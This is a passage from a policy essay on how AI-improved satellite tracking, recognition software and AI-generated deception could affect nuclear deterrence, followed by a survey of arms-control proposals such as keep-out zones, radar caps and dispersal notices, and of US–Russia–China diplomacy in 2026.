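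Pimpale answers part of this objection by pointing out that many purchased parts are expensive because of the engineering and testing behind them. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. If suppliers also used AI, the savings could multiply. But someone must still run the tests, and Pimpale acknowledges in his longer essay that the speed of physical experiments will eventually limit progress, however capable the AI is.

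Cheaper missile defence would considerably improve an attacker's odds. By his figures, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If five launchers survived a first strike and each fired one warhead, the United States could aim four interceptors at each warhead and have an 81 per cent chance of stopping all five. This assumes that misses are independent and that there are no decoys. With thousands of affordable interceptors, an attacker might accept many more surviving launchers, which is why he thinks missile defence makes the whole plan viable.

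The necessary lead is also much larger than the present one. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build the necessary systems after gaining a sufficient advantage in AI, but puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would have equally good AI for most of that time and could use it to design countermeasures. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which he thinks is likely because better AI helps its developers build the next version and because governments may guard AI secrets more closely.

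Even with a lead of several years, the attacker would not win every spending contest. AI might make a radar satellite ten times cheaper, but it would not raise the price of nets, tunnels or trucks for the other side. Pimpale's argument is more persuasive for interceptors and satellites, where the leading country now pays for a lot of skilled labour, than for recognising launchers that look like other vehicles.

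### Deterrence that holds, with more accidents

Lalwani and her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think deterrence will probably survive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they pointed out that an attacker would have to find submarines, launchers and silos at once and could not rehearse the attack. The defender can respond by using nets or decoys or by driving its launchers faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are hard to disable by hacking because they are not networked and use fairly simple technology.

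Winter-Levy still sees danger, and thinks it is likely to come from the measures that preserve deterrence. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. Crews that transmit less are harder to control, and officers with authority to launch can misuse it. States would also pay for more warheads and decoys and trust one another less.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani disagree with Pimpale partly about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage grows faster, a "window of vulnerability" opens. He thinks armed forces would take much longer to test and adopt a breakthrough than engineers would take to make it. But he accepts that rivals might not notice better software for analysing existing satellite images, and so would have no reason to adapt.

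During the Cold War, the Soviet Union eventually found ways to protect its submarines, but for years before that the United States could follow many of them. A reckless government could exploit an advantage that lasted several years.

Their conclusion also depends on what leaders would regard as success. Winter-Levy describes one school of thought in which destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons is pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. A second school, called damage limitation, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so counterforce is worthwhile even if it fails to disarm the enemy. He says this second view has long been American policy. If he is right, near-perfect tracking would matter to American planners well before a perfect strike became possible.

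### Software that helps the hider

Geist's later work gives a technical reason to expect deterrence to hold. His 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty* argues that AI may help a state deceive its enemies as well as search for them. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to give the enemy a misleading picture. Geist considers total awareness unattainable because any observer has to reason from uncertain evidence.

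Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could create a window for a disarming preventive strike. If Geist is right, the rival's deception would improve along with the attacker's search. Even a 10 per cent chance that one disguise works is enough to spoil a disarming strike, so he does not need to show that deception always works.

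Geist also argues that some problems in planning such a strike may be impossible for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy agrees that they are very hard but is unwilling to say that. A program can write convincing radio messages in seconds, but deception also requires people to build transmitters and put decoys on the roads.

Deception can deter an attack only if the enemy suspects it, though an unsuspected disguise may still save launchers during a war. A state therefore has reason to reveal that it uses deception while keeping its methods secret. It must also trust those methods, or it will still feel pressure to fire early.

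An attacker could also use fog-of-war machines to hide its preparations, or to confuse the victim's warning system during the first minutes of an attack. The same techniques could make a harmless exercise look like an attack, so more deception might make launchers safer but also cause more false alarms. This may be why Geist argues that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces remain hidden.

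### Uses that make war less likely

The software that recognises launchers could also help a government recognise a real attack. Horowitz suggests that faster detection could give leaders more time to think before they respond. If a program confirmed an attack in one minute instead of four, leaders would gain three minutes of a missile's roughly 30-minute flight. Geist and Lohn think more reliable warning could prevent a repeat of 1983.

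How much better warning software reduces the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how officers respond to it. If the software produced a tenth as many false alarms but officers were ten times as likely to act on each one, the risk would stay the same. Adding a second warning sensor that works on a different principle would be safer.

Resilient communications can ease leaders' fear that an enemy could cut them off from their forces. A president who expects orders to get through has less reason to fire quickly or delegate launch authority. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts, and some bunkers in other countries are about 700 metres underground. AI can help both defenders and attackers find weaknesses in the networks that connect such systems, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

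Satellite images and recognition software can also help countries check that others are keeping an arms agreement. Verification requires much less persistent coverage than targeting, because a count of launchers or silos may be useful even if the photographs are days old, while an attacker needs positions that are only minutes old. However, satellites good enough for targeting can do both jobs.

Geist and Lohn describe a possible virtuous cycle in which better intelligence shows each side that the other is not preparing to attack, so both can keep smaller arsenals and feel safer. This would require roughly equal access to intelligence, peaceful intentions and well-founded trust in the software. North Korea and Pakistan are far from having equal access, and a state that can see little of its enemy while its enemy sees everything will probably feel less safe.

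### Evidence that would favour each position

| Position | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Lieber and Press: concealment is eroding | Sensors keep track of most launchers for weeks while crews use disguise and radio silence | Crews regularly escape with cheap countermeasures |
| Pimpale: a large AI lead reverses the cost-exchange ratio | Satellites and interceptors become about ten times cheaper in one country, and its AI lead grows to years | Rivals catch up within months, or testing and production keep prices high |
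| Winter-Levy and Lalwani: deterrence holds but accidents grow more likely | Threatened states adapt in time, and dangerous incidents involve alerts or delegated authority | A nuclear state fails for years to answer a serious threat to its forces |
| Geist: AI helps deception | New decoys and false signals keep fooling software after its developers retrain it | Combined sensors quickly expose each new deception |
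| Geist and Lohn: belief alone can destabilise | A state changes its alert posture because of a tracking system that does not work | States wait for proof before they respond |

Outsiders can follow some of this evidence, such as satellite prices, the gap between American and Chinese AI, and the size of arsenals. But the results of exercises against hidden launchers are mostly secret, and states have reason to conceal both good tracking systems and good disguises. Horowitz thinks there is still too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

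## Proposals to limit the race

A state that fears for its nuclear weapons can protect them better or try to persuade its rivals to limit their tracking. Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, considers both options in *The Standstill Conundrum*.

### Gottemoeller's options

Her military options, none of which needs a rival's consent, include better concealment, electronic countermeasures, weapons that can withstand more damage, and active defences. She concedes that it is hard to build defences that stop every warhead, but even imperfect ones can help. Suppose an attacker fires one warhead at each of 100 launchers and would destroy 95 of them if there were no defences. If interceptors stopped half the warheads, about 52 launchers would survive instead of five. Doubling the attack to two warheads per launcher would still leave about 28, if each shot succeeds or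 fails independently.

Gottemoeller also mentions interfering with the enemy's command systems. This could disrupt an attack, but it would alarm the enemy, because a country preparing a first strike would do the same.

The simplest of Gottemoeller's diplomatic options is a promise of sanctuary, in which nuclear states declare that they will not target one another's retaliatory forces. Nobody could check this directly, because target lists are secret and easy to change. A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of those installations every January. Mobile launchers would need a different method, because sharing their positions would defeat the purpose of moving them. Gottemoeller treats sanctuary as a basis for other measures, some of which states could verify.

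She also wants rivals to make their behaviour more predictable by exchanging information, setting up secure lines between leaders and talking frankly about how each side keeps its forces safe. She suggests extending an old rule to the new sensors. Until the rule lapsed with New START, American and Russian arms treaties generally barred each side from interfering with the satellites that the other used to check compliance. A new rule covering every radar and camera in orbit would also protect the satellites that track launchers. Russia might have to stop using its Peresvet lasers to hide its mobile missiles, while the United States kept its sensors.

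Gottemoeller's last option is to limit the technology itself. She finds the history of such controls discouraging and leaves the details open, but arms-control specialists have discussed several specific limits.

### Keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites

Many early-warning and military communication satellites are in geostationary orbit. If a foreign satellite approaches one, the owner cannot tell whether it is inspecting or preparing to attack. Under a keep-out agreement, the United States, Russia and China would promise to stay a minimum distance from one another's satellites. A satellite that came closer would then give the owner some warning of a possible attack.

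A larger keep-out zone around a satellite would give more warning of an approach. Another satellite closing at 100 metres a second would take 17 minutes to cross a 100-kilometre zone and 83 minutes to cross a 500-kilometre one. But geostationary orbit is only about 265,000 kilometres around and already holds several hundred working satellites. Zones extending 500 kilometres in every direction would leave room for only 265 satellites side by side, so an agreement on zones that large would have to be limited to a short list of important satellites.

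Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because telescopes can follow objects at that height. But the zones would restrict the US Space Force's planned inspection satellites, and they would not protect against jamming or missiles fired from the ground.

Keep-out zones would not stop anyone from tracking launchers either. Tracking satellites fly in low orbit, where they pass one another at several kilometres a second. The benefit would be indirect, since a government that trusts its warning satellites has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran describe how replacing a few high-altitude satellites with large numbers in low orbit could provide part of the same benefit without an agreement.

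### Limits on radar constellations

A cap on radar satellites would restrict tracking directly. Suppose each satellite passes over a given road twice a day and the passes are evenly spaced. With 20 satellites, the gaps between passes would last 36 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive 30 kilometres. With 300, the gaps would last 2.4 minutes, long enough to drive only two kilometres. A cap near 20 would therefore leave crews time to move and hide, while one near 300 would achieve little.

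Other countries could count the radars in use by detecting the pulses they must transmit, but could not easily count radars that stay switched off until a war. According to Fetter and Sankaran, SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in April 2024, and nobody can inspect thousands of satellites in orbit for hidden equipment. A country could also break the cap quickly by keeping small radar satellites in storage. If it could launch 60 on one rocket, it could go from 20 to 80 in a day.

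The three major powers could not make such a cap work alone. Companies such as ICEYE and allies such as South Korea also have radar satellites, so the agreement would have to cover anyone who could supply images. The United States would also have to abandon most of the hundreds of satellites the Space Force is planning. It would give up less under limits on orbits, but because of the latitudes of the missile bases, those limits could reassure Russia much more than China.

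### Agreed patrol areas for submarines

A similar proposal for the sea would set aside areas where a country's missile submarines could patrol without rivals hunting them. Russia might choose the Sea of Okhotsk, for example, and the United States would have to keep its attack submarines, patrol aircraft and seabed sensors out. The United States would gain little from an area of its own, because its submarines already hide in the open ocean.

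The protected country would use the sensors that guard its bastion to check compliance. But to accuse the United States of an intrusion, Russia would have to disclose that it had detected an American submarine, which would help the US Navy work out how good Russian sonar is. Russia might prefer to stay silent, and the agreement would then do little to deter cheating.

Confining submarines to an agreed area also makes them easier to find if the rival cheats. An area of 500,000 square kilometres is one six-hundredth the size of the American patrol area. A protected area for China would be even harder to establish, because several countries have competing claims in the South China Sea and the US Navy operates there for reasons unrelated to nuclear war. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese warships could shelter in the protected area. A wartime exception would prevent this but remove the protection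 when the missile submarines needed it most.

### Notice of dispersals and exercises

Notification would restrict armed forces least, and it has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce test launches of long-range missiles, and in 1989 to announce major strategic exercises. Their 1991 treaty, START I, limited dispersals for exercises but left each side free to send its launchers out in a crisis. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests to each other.

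A notice of dispersal could give the date, the number of launchers and the expected length of the exercise without revealing the route. The other side's satellites could check some of this, but not the reason for the movement, so a government planning an attack could falsely describe the dispersal as an exercise.

Suppose that of every 100 dispersals, 95 are exercises and five are preparations for war. The government announces 90 per cent of the exercises and, as a disguise, half of the real preparations. An announced dispersal then has about a 3 per cent chance of being a preparation for war, compared with 5 per cent if there were no notices at all. An unannounced dispersal has about a 21 per cent chance. Notices would calm a rival most of the time, but a headquarters that forgot to send one could cause more alarm than if the system didn't exist.

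### Unilateral restraint in targeting

A government can also restrain itself without an agreement. An American president could, for instance, require presidential approval for conventional attacks on any launcher that might carry a nuclear missile. In a war with China, this would protect the nuclear DF-26 launchers, but also the conventional ones that threaten American ships.

China could not verify such an order, and the president could reverse it at any time. But China could see some of the weapons that the United States bought and where it based them. A decision not to station fast missiles within a few minutes' flight of Chinese launchers would therefore reassure China more than a promise about targets.

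Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. A single government could take either step before others do. The second step would in effect rule out a nuclear first strike, but it would still permit a conventional attack on launchers.

### Why software is hard to limit

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count. A classifier would be harder to limit, because its owner can copy it in minutes and a program that finds fuel tankers might need little further training to find launchers. Gottemoeller accepts that limits on hardware like those in past treaties would not be enough.

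Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices. But a country would have good reason to refuse an audit of its recognition software, because a rival who could test the program could learn which disguises fool it. Limits would therefore have to apply mainly to what other countries can observe, such as satellites, drones, weapons and submarine operations. These limits could slow efforts to track mobile weapons even if the software kept improving.

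### Sensors with other uses

Armed forces want the same satellites for conventional war, so they would resist a low cap on them. A cap could also hamper treaty verification, which Gottemoeller expects the new sensors and data analysis to improve greatly.

But verification can work with few images. Under START I, each side could ask the other to display the mobile launchers at a chosen base in the open, where satellites could count them. The owner knew when and where its launchers would be visible, and could hide them again afterwards. A constellation small enough to leave long gaps in coverage would still be enough for this. Limiting constellations to that size is harder to reconcile with the needs of conventional war, because a commander hunting ordinary missile trucks needs the same frequent images as one hunting nuclear launchers.

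### Why the leader might accept a limit

The United States would give up more than its rivals under limits on tracking because it has the best tracking satellites. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 about sharing AI with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI as a whole, but the same reasoning would apply to tracking.

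However, if fear for its launchers leads the rival to adopt launch on warning, a mistaken launch becomes more likely. With the invented false-alarm rates used earlier, a single country's chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years would rise from about 3 to about 26 per cent. The leader would face that risk every year, while its tracking advantage would limit damage only if a war broke out. Even then, any missiles the rival fired on warning would have left before the leader's warheads arrived.

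This argument is persuasive only if a limit on tracking would change the rival's posture. China also has to consider American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so it might keep missiles ready to fire even if the United States stopped adding satellites. Washington could ask China for something in return, such as a commitment to keep warheads out of its new silos, but it would need inspections to verify compliance.

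The leading country may also expect to lose its advantage. Gottemoeller thought in 2021 that the American lead in satellite sensing would probably be short-lived, with China close behind. If she is right, the United States has more to trade in negotiations now than it will later.

### Diplomacy since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. American and Russian officials met in Abu Dhabi that week and restored a high-level military channel closed since 2021. The Kremlin said both sides saw a need to begin arms talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

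By late September the talks had still not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

The American and Chinese conditions for talks conflict. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (IBC World News, *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty*, 2026). China insists that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals. In May, China and Russia also called Golden Dome a threat to strategic stability (Gulf Today, 2026), so they would probably want any agreement on tracking to cover missile defence as well.

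Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration sets no limits on arsenals and does not mention surveillance or AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that it also sets no deadline or format for the dialogue.

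Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi made a more specific proposal, for regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. They could use such a mechanism to notify each other when they disperse mobile nuclear weapons, though there is no sign that the leaders discussed this.

### Human control and the AI dialogue

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle does not cover the search for targets, so software could pick out every launcher on a target list as long as a person ordered the attack. It also does not cover conventional strikes on nuclear forces, or a warning program whose false alarm a president might believe. Kimball writes that nuclear states have not agreed on definitions of human control or held sustained talks on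 how to put it into practice.

The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is broader but even less specific about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House described it as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", with a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government using almost the same words. Neither description mentions surveillance of nuclear forces.

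On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could extend the second topic to military targeting, but he did not suggest that they would.

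The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Notices of dispersals and exercises would fit more naturally there than in the AI dialogue, but CBS News reports that China's one-page account of the summit gave few details.
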